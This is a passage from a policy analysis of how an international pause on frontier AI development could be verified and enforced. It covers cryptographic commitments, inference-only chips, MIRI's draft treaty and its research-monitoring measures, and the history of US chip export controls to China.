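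They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort (elsewhere they say "a few years"). Even then, rules for AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable, because the devices move around and states have strong reasons to keep them secret.

The main difficulty is to let a rival check a computation without showing it the contents. Harack and colleagues propose a method with three stages:

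1. A chip or network device produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies a piece of data without revealing it. The state cannot later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
2. The state sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and continue to guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

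An inspector could confirm that a training run was legal without seeing the code or the model. Both sides would still have to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously to make sure nobody had tampered with it or connected hidden equipment.

Preparation time depends on where the checking equipment goes. Some leading chips already have the features needed to produce commitments. Engineers might design, build and install separate network devices in as little as several months, though Harack and colleagues say many questions about doing this at scale remain open. New features inside AI chips would take several years to become common. A rival would also struggle to trust them, because nobody can check an advanced chip's entire structure without destroying it.

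Astral Codex Ten gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years for the technology Plan A needs. Either estimate fits between the agreement in 2029 and the pause in 2035. But the countries would need to monitor existing chips from the start, and a pause agreed in an emergency might leave no time to prepare.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simpler methods would be enough. Inspectors could work beside laboratory and data centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. Harack and colleagues agree that governments could set up such checks comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable and too great a security risk to be the only way of verifying an agreement.

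This is a reason to expect some kinds of intrusiveness to fall during a long pause. A government in a hurry would have to let foreign inspectors question its researchers and read their work. Given a few years, it could replace much of this with equipment that reveals only whether a computation followed the rules. But the equipment would probably spread to more machines over the same period, and each side would still have to let its rival inspect the equipment. Friedman asks who would inspect facilities linked to the military. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, which would be much easier before the centres are built.

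### Where the talks stand

The two governments have agreed to far less than Plan A. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

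President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports him saying that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements from the talks. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

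Even the incident channel needs new domestic institutions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. They would probably also need technical staff to handle the reports, he said. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Plan A would require the same governments to agree by 2029 to open nearly all of their AI data centres to each other's auditors.

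## A ten-year pause enforced through chip production

The pause that Gan models gets harder to police each year because both countries keep adding chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would make inference-only chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register the training chips already in service, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as replacements arrived.

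In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint ran in English, three of the researchers (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) argue that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped.

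### What an inference-only chip leaves out

During training, chips run a model on examples, measure the errors in its output, and work backwards through the network to find and adjust the parameters that caused them. During inference, when chips answer a user's question, they only run the model and leave its parameters unchanged. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also make it run only models that had passed a safety standard.

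Designers could also limit the chip's links to other chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training a model with a trillion parameters takes tens of thousands of chips communicating as one system, because every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next training step can begin.

A stricter design builds one approved model into the circuits. The start-up Taalas has developed such chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, a newsletter article, Taalas changes only two of a chip's roughly 100 metal layers to switch to another model. This takes about two months, while custom chips normally take years. Eichengreen and colleagues note that these chips are not very attractive now because developers replace their best models so often. A pause on new models would remove much of that drawback.

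### From the old chips to the new

Factories could not switch to inference-only chips on the first day of the pause, because engineers still have to develop chips that are reliably bad at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of such chips as medium in 2025 and estimated that developing them would take one to four years.

Replacing the old chips would take longer still. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate, the world's stock will reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with some 32 million of them added during the year. If factories later made inference-only chips at that pace, they would need about 20 months to replace the whole stock. For a pause that began in January 2027, these assumptions give a rough timetable:

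| Stage | If the new chips take one year | If the new chips take four years | What inspectors watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training chips; owners register the old ones | 2027 | 2027 to 2030 | Factories, all known AI chips and what they are computing; search for hidden chips |
| Inference-only chips replace the old ones | 2028 to autumn 2029 | 2031 to autumn 2032 | The same, plus new chip designs and approved models, but fewer old chips each month |
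| Only inference-only chips remain in ordinary use | Late 2029 to 2036 | Late 2032 to 2036 | Factories, lithography machines, chip designs and approved models; any old chips still missing |

The most intrusive monitoring would last about three to six of the ten years. It could last longer if owners kept running their old chips alongside the new ones, which they might do if demand for inference kept growing.

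In the first stage, inspectors would have to monitor AI chips wherever they were, including those at universities and small cloud companies. Owners could configure their chips to make training difficult, but Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for verifying this will probably take some time to become reliable. A pause that began soon would therefore depend on inspectors with wide access to data centres, their records and their staff.

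Once the old chips were gone, control over chip production would largely replace monitoring of how chips are used. Inspectors could check a sample of an ordinary data centre's chips to confirm they were the approved kind, without needing to know what it was computing or to read any code or users' questions. The search for hidden chips could also wind down, because the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed and their owners could not replace them. Both changes depend on nobody secretly making new training chips.

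### Checks that would last as long as the pause

Few companies could make such chips. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to move one unnoticed. Refined rare earths come from a few countries, and high-purity quartz from a handful of places. Eichengreen and colleagues think controls on training chips, advanced lithography machines and rare earths would provide much of the enforcement a pause needs.

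China has probably come closest to building its own complete supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. He thinks neither superpower could easily build a full supply chain in secret if both countries' intelligence agencies were looking for one. If either refused to join the pause, controls on suppliers could slow it but might not stop it.

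Barnett also thinks new chip production is much easier to track than chips already sold. But this advantage depends on the industry staying concentrated, and he mentions the speculative possibility that somebody will find a way to make AI chips without today's huge factories. Over ten years, governments would have to watch for new manufacturing methods as well as illegal use of existing ones.

Inspectors would need continuing access to the factories, because the same production lines can make both kinds of chip. They would have to check what each factory was making against the approved designs. Annual visits might not be enough. If a manufacturer can use Taalas's method to build a different model into its chips within two months by changing two layers, it could switch to a forbidden model and back between visits.

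Somebody would also have to approve each new chip design. Engineers could test a design by trying to train a model on it, and would need to repeat the test when new training methods appeared.

Approving the models may cause more disputes. The United States and China would each want their own companies' models on the approved list and might favour safety tests that those models pass. A company whose model was on the list would have no new rivals, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn in Mint that the frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. If testers later found a serious flaw in a model built into the metal, owners might have to replace the chips.

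Eichengreen and colleagues would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers could still use training chips for declared, transparent work. For all ten years, inspectors would have to monitor what the researchers were computing. But the preserves would concentrate this detailed monitoring in a few places where people had chosen to work.

A hardwired pause would therefore need a lasting institution from the start, with authority over factories, chip designs and models. In the later years, most of the people the institution dealt with would work in the chip and AI industries.

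### Whether the pause could hold for ten years

The case for ten years rests mainly on the size of a frontier training run. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Eichengreen and colleagues say a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra. If the chips were declared, the cheat would have to convince inspectors throughout that time that the chips were being used for something else, such as profitable inference.

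A cheat with hidden chips would not have to keep up this pretence. Krueger (2026), another of the working paper's authors, estimates in the article *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That is far more optimistic than other estimates. Plan A assumes 98.5%, and Koopmanschap and Barten thought public sources would leave about a million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

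Fithian is optimistic because AI chips are expensive equipment with long paper trails. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but it is less convincing about smuggled chips or an intelligence agency, which has no tax bill to reduce.

The difference between 99.9% and 98.5% greatly affects how long a large training run on the missing chips would take. Suppose one state held every missing chip and wanted to do a training run ten times as large as Astra's. Astra's run used 100,000 chips for five months, or 500,000 chip-months, so the larger run would take 5 million. If 0.1% of a stock of 50 million chips were missing, the state would have 50,000 chips and need just over eight years. If 1.5% were missing, it would have 750,000 chips and need less than seven months.

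These figures treat the chips that trained Astra as H100s. If they were faster, the hidden chips would take longer to complete the run. One state would also have difficulty collecting all the missing chips and powering them. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 50,000 chips would draw about 50 megawatts and 750,000 would draw about 750 megawatts. The state could split 50,000 chips among six or more sites too small for satellites to detect reliably, but it would need more than 75 such sites for 750,000.

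More efficient training makes even the smaller number of chips dangerous. If efficiency tripled each year, a state that started two years into the pause could do the same work with the 50,000 chips in about 11 months. If efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, a state that started after five years would need about 13 months. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in a forum post, *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, that every policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for governments to control. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to detect an evader training a small model on a single computer.

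The plan would probably slow these efficiency gains more than a compute cap would, because it would gradually remove the chips researchers use for small experiments. A cap would let those experiments continue. How much this helps depends partly on whether the ban covers the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also train small models. If it doesn't, researchers could keep finding more efficient methods unless governments restricted their work. Ten years seems achievable if governments find nearly all the old chips and efficiency gains slow considerably. If efficiency keeps improving at the rates estimated for recent years, the pause could become unreliable within a few years.

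Eichengreen and colleagues also rely on states having something to lose, since a government that cheats may gain in the short run but give up years of cooperation. Here the plan has an advantage over the pause in Gan's model, because a cheat's supply of training chips would shrink instead of doubling every six months. The plan would also reduce the compute overhang at the end of the pause, because developers would have to wait for factories to make new training chips before starting very large runs. That delay would give governments some time to react.

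### Turning inference chips back into training chips

Chips sold for inference today do not meet the plan's requirements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives Amazon's Inferentia, Groq's chips and the Sohu chip as examples of inference hardware. But it cites a 2023 blog post that describes training on Inferentia, and it concludes that people could probably repurpose some of these chips without much effort. Others may already be poor enough at training because they carry out operations in a fixed order. Future chips would have to be designed to be inefficient at training, and their designers should expect states to try hard to overcome the restrictions.

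A chip has to make training much less efficient, but not impossible. If a design made training 100 times less efficient, repeating Astra's run would take 10 million chips instead of 100,000. Nobody could take over that many without attracting attention. But better training methods would weaken this protection too. If they tripled efficiency each year, they would cancel out the hundredfold penalty in a little over four years.

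Building an approved model into a chip's metal wiring offers better protection, since nobody can load a new model onto the chip. But a cheater could still openly use such chips to produce training data for a small hidden cluster.

### What the plan would cost

Krueger says the world can pause without "tanking the U.S. economy". People could keep using today's models, and new chips would eventually let more people use them at once. But the transition would be expensive. At the draft treaty's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, 50 million would cost about $1.6 trillion. Owners would lose much less than that, because newer chips cost less for the same performance, old ones lose value anyway, and owners could use theirs for inference until the replacements arrived.

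Banning training chips would also cause a shortage. If factories stopped making them in 2027 and engineers needed four years to prepare inference-only chips, computing capacity for AI would hardly grow until 2031. Governments could avoid this by waiting to ban training chips until the inference-only chips were ready, but the stock of training chips they had to find and retire would keep growing in the meantime.

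The largest loss from the pause might be the benefits, in medicine for instance, of the models that nobody trained. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much economic value or welfare the world would lose for each unit of time without frontier training, and says he has not seen a great analysis of the question. Eichengreen and colleagues respond to the complaint about slower progress by saying that slowing AI is the purpose of the plan. That is a fair answer to someone who shares their view of the danger, but a government would still want to know how large the lost benefits would be.

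### Whether a broader ban is easier to check

Some campaigners would go further and have governments dismantle the AI chip industry. They argue that this would be easier to enforce than regulation, because if no AI chips were allowed, inspectors could prove a violation by finding a working cluster, without having to determine what it was used for. Under regulation, rival governments have to agree on which computations to allow and how to test whether a model is safe, and each has a reason to prefer tests that suit its own companies. They also have to check millions of chips that could be switched to forbidden work.

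The campaigners also argue that a state with chips could abandon an agreement and train a dangerous new model in months, or adapt an existing one in days. If governments had dismantled the factories as well, a violator would first have to rebuild the supply chain, which the campaigners think would probably give other states years to negotiate.

The argument holds for much of the work of inspection. Inspectors have to decide whether a chip can train a frontier model, which is easier than deciding whether a particular training run is dangerous. The inference-only rule that the AI Futures Project suggests for short pauses is simple to enforce for the same reason, and a hardwired pause extends that reasoning to hardware.

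But a ban on training does not stop developers from making a model more capable by running it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how they can have it attempt a problem many times, reason at length before answering, or work through a program that gives it tools and divides up its tasks. With these methods, a model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP can show frontier-level abilities. *Beyond Training* calls them the main way of producing new capabilities at the frontier today. That may be an overstatement, given how much companies still spend on training, but the methods clearly work, and a hardwired pause would supply ever more chips for them. Holliday says the plan would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training successors, but it would not prevent them from writing better tools for themselves.

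Governments could respond by restricting what people do with approved models. Inspectors would then have to separate permitted from forbidden use again, this time from users' requests, and a developer could split a forbidden project into requests that each looked harmless. Governments could avoid these judgements by banning AI chips altogether, but everybody would then lose the AI services that the hardwired pause is meant to preserve, and many more people and companies would have a reason to evade the ban. A broader ban makes violations easier to recognise but not necessarily easier to find, because inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

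The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments should stop trying to halt AI and should instead control its most dangerous uses, because knowledge that has spread cannot be taken back. The hardwired pause answers part of this objection by controlling machines instead of knowledge. Controlling uses could also be more intrusive than guarding factories, since it requires finding out what users are doing. The alternative to such monitoring is an order that affects everyone. According to the article, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company could comply only by disabling them for all its users.

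## An open-ended worldwide halt that also covers research

A hardwired pause would last about ten years and would control factories more than scientists. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 has no end date, aims to bring in every country, and would make some AI research illegal. The drafters concede that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and suggest smaller agreements that could lead up to it.

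### A treaty with no end date

The treaty would be "of unlimited duration". Conditions for lifting the restrictions appear only in the accompanying report. The treaty's articles leave the decision to an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus. The halt would therefore continue until both governments agreed to relax it or one of them left.

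Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. They would rather prepare for a long halt that governments can cut short. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. Because of these problems, a government might want the halt to continue even if it was satisfied about alignment.

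A state could leave by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to disable or give up all its monitored clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, by force if necessary. The drafters say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

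But a government that left the agreement to build advanced AI would have little reason to surrender its chips first. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. The drafters mention, but did not include, a stronger deterrent in which chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences.

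### From the largest runs to small clusters

The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would affect few developers by itself, since only 50 to 100 models had used that much compute by mid-2025. The treaty's other limits would affect many more developers.

The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. It is meant to stop people from greatly improving models they have already downloaded, which governments cannot recall. At 40% utilisation, 32 H100s could reach this limit in 90 days. A company that had never trained a large model could therefore break the rule by adapting somebody else's.

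Training a new model with more than 10^22 FLOP but less than the banned amount would be legal but closely supervised. The developer would have to show the monitors all its code and training data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The monitors could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

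Supervising a permitted run is more intrusive than enforcing the ban, because inspectors have to read the developer's work. To enforce the ban, they have to establish only that no large run is taking place, which they can sometimes do from outside the building.

The limit on unmonitored hardware, 16 H100-equivalents, is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. The limit would also apply to memory and to chips in different places that work together over fast connections, so that owners could not evade it by splitting up a large cluster. Governments would have to update their register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. They would have to count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

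The treaty gives governments 120 days to find all these clusters and move them into monitored facilities, but the drafters' timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period seems more realistic because small clusters are hard to find, so many governments would probably miss the 120-day deadline.

Even with a complete register, some training runs that should be reported might not be. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week. A laboratory just within the hardware limit would therefore have to report its longer runs, but nobody would be monitoring its chips to check that it did.

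### Why the drafters would restrict research

Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for doing it anyway.

The first is that training would need less and less computing power, so monitoring would eventually have to cover consumer computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor these and think it would be wrong to try. The treaty would restrict research partly to keep its inspectors out of people's homes.

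They also worry about sudden advances, citing an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If efficiency rose steadily, governments would see the treaty weakening and could respond, but a single invention might weaken it with little warning.

Their third reason is that AI might advance through something other than deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Other approaches would probably need much less compute, and limits on chips might then achieve very little.

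The last two reasons are the strongest arguments for restricting research, because lowering a cap every year would not protect against either danger. But the research they concern is also the hardest to detect. The drafters admit that a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

The restrictions cover four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
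- ways to train models across many sites, outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A new research office would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning legal but monitored. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. This boundary may be hard to draw, because a better way of training a model to design drugs, for instance, might also work for a chatbot. Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless AI is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the idea.

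### How many researchers the treaty would affect

The drafters' estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of people depends on whom the monitors count. Six reports on leading AI models name about 2,700 contributors in total, and the drafters use this to estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

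Extending the halt to chip research would add many more people to monitor. The largest chip companies and their suppliers employ about a million people, although only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead of their employees, because a small group of people could hardly build an advanced chip factory on their own.

The treaty would require each government to have an agency that kept in touch with AI researchers working near the prohibited areas and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in risky organisations. People who had left the field could still face interviews, because they would know how to do the prohibited work.

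### Twenty-eight ways to check

The draft treaty leaves most details of how to check research for later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) fills in some of them by describing 28 possible measures. About 17 concern people or their work, eight concern chips or models, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Scher informally ranks the measures by weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research needed to develop them, but does not score feasibility or invasiveness separately.

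The table describes eight of the measures.

| Measure | What the monitors would examine | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Reports from insiders | Easy to set up | Somebody has to come forward |
| Interviews | What researchers and officials say about their work | Easy to set up | People can lie |
| Resident auditors | Daily work at declared organisations | Nuclear regulators already do this at American power plants | No help against secret projects |
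| Monitoring software | Activity on researchers' work devices | Common in companies, but new for outside inspectors | Researchers could use other devices |
| Review before publication | Research results | Nuclear and patent law offer precedents | No help against research kept secret |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment records and documents | Companies could adapt existing tools | Inspectors must confirm that every review takes place and that nobody has fooled the software |
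| Review of training runs | Code used on monitored chips | Needs development | Misses secret data centres |
| Monitoring of inference | Users' prompts and models' answers | AI companies already screen for other misuse | Users can disguise their requests |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. Whistleblowing is also among the least invasive measures, since nobody has to monitor the people who stay silent. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Its drafters considered rewards too, but note that another government might see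 them as payments to its citizens for betraying their country.

Some of the other measures would intrude heavily on researchers' lives. Inspectors could make them work in secure rooms without their own phones or computers. Police could run sting operations, pretending to recruit for a secret project. Scher also suggests lie detectors as an extra check, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal from a test could be a reason to investigate further.

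For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. Software would read code and experiment records, then pass only suspected violations to a human inspector. He also thinks it would be particularly useful to review training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This would stop a secret project that had invented a better method from using a large declared data centre to exploit it.

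Scher worries most about secret data centres. The treaty lets people keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, though larger experiments to test ideas at scale would be easier to detect.

The law itself might prevent more research than inspectors would. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authorities would catch violators.

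Automating AI research could make much of the monitoring of people obsolete. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any such treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need computing power but few or no experts, so there might be nobody to interview or to blow the whistle. Monitors would have to rely more on checking what AI models were doing. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. But people write many of those systems' prompts, so software would have to scan the prompts of everyone who used a monitored data centre.

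Governments could avoid some of this by allowing chips to run only approved models that were poor at AI research. They could also keep new models from learning the skills for AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. Scher notes that no one can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so an approved model might be more capable than its testers thought.

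### Scientific freedom, speech and privacy

Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member state could legally teach, publish or fund prohibited research. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for such restrictions. This American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. It remains unclear whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. The Supreme Court might have decided the question after a publisher tried to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

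The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Nuclear secrecy grew out of a government project, while AI methods are already common knowledge among companies and universities around the world. Encryption is probably a closer comparison, because it too depends on mathematics with many peaceful uses. Until 1996, the United States treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its spread.

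The drafters also cite gentler precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publications, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But Scher thinks penalties might eventually include prison, and the drafters raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

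With penalties like these, researchers would need to know exactly what was forbidden. Yet the head of the monitoring body could change the restrictions immediately in an emergency, so a project might become illegal partway through. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, which would prevent some accidental violations but would also mean asking permission to begin. Researchers could ask the monitoring body to clarify or change a classification, but the draft provides no independent tribunal to hear an appeal if it refused.

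The draft includes some protections for private information. Inspectors could not remove data from a training facility, and their reports would have to leave out as many personal and commercial secrets as possible. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. This might protect a researcher in a democracy, but in a repressive state it would let the government hear what a potential whistleblower said.

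People who favour a halt wrote both the treaty and the list of measures, and they acknowledge the danger of abuse. Scher warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues propose shared international control, narrow powers and openness about how officials use those powers. These principles are sensible, but a government would have to write them into specific rules and provide courts to enforce them before researchers could rely on them. The drafters also argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten freedom more than their treaty would.

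### States outside the agreement

Restrictions on research are easier to escape than restrictions on large data centres, because researchers can move abroad. In a post about countries that refuse to join the halt, MIRI warns that even a few experts could greatly help a rival programme. Companies in member states might also move forbidden work to countries that inspectors could not enter.

MIRI's proposal relies mainly on controlling the supply of chips. Member countries could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Other countries could buy neither chips nor the machines to make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. They could also face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. Members would share the use of their data centres and help poorer countries pay for monitoring.

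Under the ban on research, citizens of member states could not legally fund a forbidden project in any country, or teach or help the people working on it. Those who moved abroad to join one would risk arrest. Governments would offer researchers with sensitive knowledge jobs in safer fields and discourage them from travelling to some countries, so even those who had broken no rule might find it harder to travel.

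The treaty would let members sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined, but only as a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate. But a single member could decide that the evidence was strong enough to attack, and the Executive Council might review that decision only after the attack. The council could then punish the attacker if it found the attack unjustified.

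The treaty would set the rights and limits of inspectors in member countries, but members would rely on satellites and spies to monitor countries that hadn't joined. Persuading a country to join would therefore mean more official inspections there, but probably less spying and a lower risk of attack.

MIRI acknowledges that researchers outside the agreement could eventually find methods efficient enough to overcome the members' advantage in chips, but it expects that a state with few chips would need many years to do this. Holdouts are therefore much less worrying during a pause of a year or two than during a halt with no end date.

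### The permanent monitoring body

A halt this long and broad would need a large permanent organisation, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. It would have separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them, controlling research, testing models and collecting intelligence from member states.

Supervising the data centres alone would be a huge job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with the help of more than 1,400 cameras, whereas a cap of 10^24 FLOP would mean supervising thousands or tens of thousands of sites, unless owners first moved their chips into fewer places. The body could order owners to move their chips in this way, slow them down, disconnect them or switch them off.

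The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year. This would address the main problem in Gan's model, the build-up of chips during a pause. But the authorities would then have to decide how much computing power the world needed for permitted uses.

The body's director-general could tighten the training cap, the limit on unmonitored clusters or the restrictions on research without waiting for the council. These emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. The council would choose the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them. It would also set the budget. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions. All member states would meet every three years to review the treaty.

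These checks would protect the United States and China much better than anyone else. The council could ignore amendments suggested by other members, and any amendments it adopted would apply without their vote. A country that objected could leave, but only by giving up its AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other powerful states, which would spread power more widely but make consensus harder to reach.

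The council's veto could also block the most important inspections. If the United States suspected a secret laboratory in China, China would have to approve the challenge inspection, and the same would apply in reverse. Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The treaty limits these visits to 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the number.

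The drafters expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to fill the gap by investigating on their own. Alternatively, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

Some of the monitoring could become less intrusive over time. The drafters think engineers would need two to five years to develop chip security features that even a state would struggle to defeat. Adding these to existing chips might take another one or two years. Inspectors could then monitor many chips remotely, and owners would no longer need to keep them in central facilities. The organisation would still have to exist but might need fewer people inside data centres.

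### How long the agreement would stay sufficient

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They repeated both points in the July 2026 conference version.

The treaty's monitoring body would test models trained within the limits, and if they became more capable, it could lower the cap or restrict more research. But lowering the hardware limit would soon become impractical, because smaller clusters are harder to find. The drafters suggest that the body might eventually have to reduce the limit to eight H100-equivalents, which would offset less than eight months of progress if training efficiency tripled every year.

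Developers might also combine many small clusters. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a finding that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute cap using hardware too small to trigger monitoring. This would be expensive, but a determined developer could afford it. The proposed remedies include tracking chips and limiting unregistered hardware, both already in the draft treaty. The treaty's success would therefore depend on how many chips the authorities failed to find.

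The assumption that existing models are safe to run may fail sooner. Scher and colleagues allowed most inference because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher was proposing to screen inference for forbidden research. If governments waited to adopt the treaty until models could do most AI research themselves, they would need this more intrusive version from the first day.

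The drafters do not claim that the agreement would last as long as the danger. They foresee that leaders might one day have to either keep the agreement and risk a secret project succeeding, or abandon it and take the risk of trying to build superintelligence first.

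## What chip export controls show about evasion and black markets

Most plans for a longer halt rely on controlling chips. The United States has tried to control China's access to them since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the country. These export controls are the closest observed case of a long restriction on the goods a halt would control. The four years since have given smugglers time to adapt to the rules and the government time to respond.

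### Rules that kept changing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own. In October 2023 it extended them to more products and to other countries it considered likely smuggling routes, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes, and blacklisted another 140 organisations. A January 2025 rule set out extra checks for the companies that make and package chips.

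Other changes loosened the controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, announced in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that requirement in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

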